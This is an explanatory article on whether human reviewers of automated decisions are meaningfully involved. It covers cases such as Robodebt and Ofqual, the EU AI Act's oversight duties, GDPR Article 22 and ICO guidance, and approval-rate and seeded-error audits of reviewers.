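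Performance targets can do more damage. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because policies and performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Teaching those staff about automation bias would have done little to change the targets.

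An approval rate would be meaningless for reviewers who have no authority to change anything. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Even reviewers with real authority may use it for their employer's benefit. The EDPS describes an experiment on recruitment and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than discriminatory ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An audit that counts only inaccurate outputs as errors would miss this behaviour.

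An organisation can test whether its workflow discourages overrides. For a month, the software could require a written reason for overrides in a random half of cases only. If removing the requirement mainly increases overrides of wrong outputs, the requirement was suppressing useful corrections. If overrides of right and wrong outputs rise equally, it was only making reviewers less willing to reject outputs, whether right or wrong. The organisation could also ask for a reason after a random tenth of approvals, so that approving without thinking is not always the quickest option.

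### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs, and disregard or reverse them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system performs.

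After amendments in July 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include many systems for recruitment, public benefits and policing. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act would not cover all the systems described above, even if they operated in the EU today. Annex III includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which fits VioGén's purpose. In insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, but not claims handling. A simple rule-based system like Poland's might not count as AI under the Act, regardless of how little its reviewers do.

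Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or says what approval rate is too high. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained exactly how to comply. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that organisations are expected to test AI outputs and oversee their use, but that providers and public bodies are left to make important choices about measures and thresholds. An approval-rate audit could help fill that gap, but no organisation can assume that a regulator will accept its chosen threshold.

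Article 26 also requires organisations to keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short to audit one reviewer, which can take well over a year if low-confidence cases are rare. An organisation that plans to audit individual reviewers should set a longer period in advance and check that data-protection law allows it.

### The data-protection test

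Data-protection law already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber. UK law now explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In its guidance, the ICO asks whether a person has real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

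The regulator published more detailed draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Another firm, Burges Salmon, explains that the reviewer must understand the system's logic and limitations and consider the relevant data. The reviewer must do this for every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The draft also emphasises clear records of how and when a person was involved. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the details could change.

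Regulators recommend some of the tests that an approval-rate audit uses. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides with reasons and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, close to seeded-error tests, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The EDPS goes further on agreement rates and recommends regular external audits of how far staff rely uncritically on a system's outputs. The Dutch data-protection authority, which consulted on guidance in 2025, also expects human intervention to be more than symbolic.

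Agreement rates can mislead a regulator as easily as they can a manager. In 2019, the ICO said that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. But a good reviewer of a very accurate system will apply nearly all of its recommendations, so a regulator should ask for the error rate along with the agreement rate.

### The audit as evidence of compliance

The audit is better at showing that human involvement is missing than at proving that it is present. The team in the 1,000-decision audit caught at most 7.5% of low-confidence errors, so it would be hard to argue that its review gave people meaningful protection. A rising approval curve is weaker evidence that involvement is present, because the law requires meaningful involvement in each decision and the curve shows only an average across decisions.

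An overall approval rate can hide the decisions that matter most. In the ICO's example, the hiring manager studied the "green" candidates but barely glanced at the "red" ones. Suppose a tool scores 200 candidates green and 800 red. The manager overrides 40 of the greens after careful consideration, but approves all 800 rejections without reading the applications. The overall approval rate is 96%, but the rate is 80% for greens and 100% for reds.

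If the tool is more confident about its rejections, the manager's approval curve will rise with confidence, as a careful reviewer's should. The auditor can avoid mistaking the manager for a careful reviewer by drawing separate curves for outputs that favour the person and outputs that go against them, which would reveal a flat line at 100% for rejections. The pattern may be common, since the ICO found that managers often seemed unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

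An organisation that finds a flat curve can no longer safely assume that a person is taking the decision, though it hasn't necessarily broken the law. In the UK, the ICO lets employers either change the process so that every candidate gets a meaningful review, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and apply the legal safeguards. These include letting people contest a decision and obtain human intervention. EU law allows solely automated decisions in fewer circumstances, so an organisation there would first have to check whether an exception applies.

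A company that sells AI systems can use the audit to check whether its customers are able to review the outputs properly. If reviewers at ten customers all miss the same kind of error, the screen may be hiding the information they need. But a good result at one customer doesn't show that reviewers at another have enough time or authority. The seller can help by recording the original output, its confidence score and what the reviewer saw on screen for each decision.

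A regulator should be wary of an audit that the organisation designed and ran itself, because the organisation can choose easy planted errors, exclude awkward cases or pick the threshold after seeing the results. The regulator could ask for the test plan, the raw decisions and a sample of cases to check independently. However, if regulators penalise only honest companies whose audits show poor results, others will learn not to run the test. A company that finds its reviewers catch 8% of planted errors has created written evidence against itself, while a competitor that never ran the test can still say that a person approves every decision.

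Knowing that reviewers catch 70% of errors is little help to a claimant if nobody opened that claimant's file. The best evidence for the claimant is the record of the individual decision, showing what the reviewer saw, which documents they opened and whether they could have changed the result.
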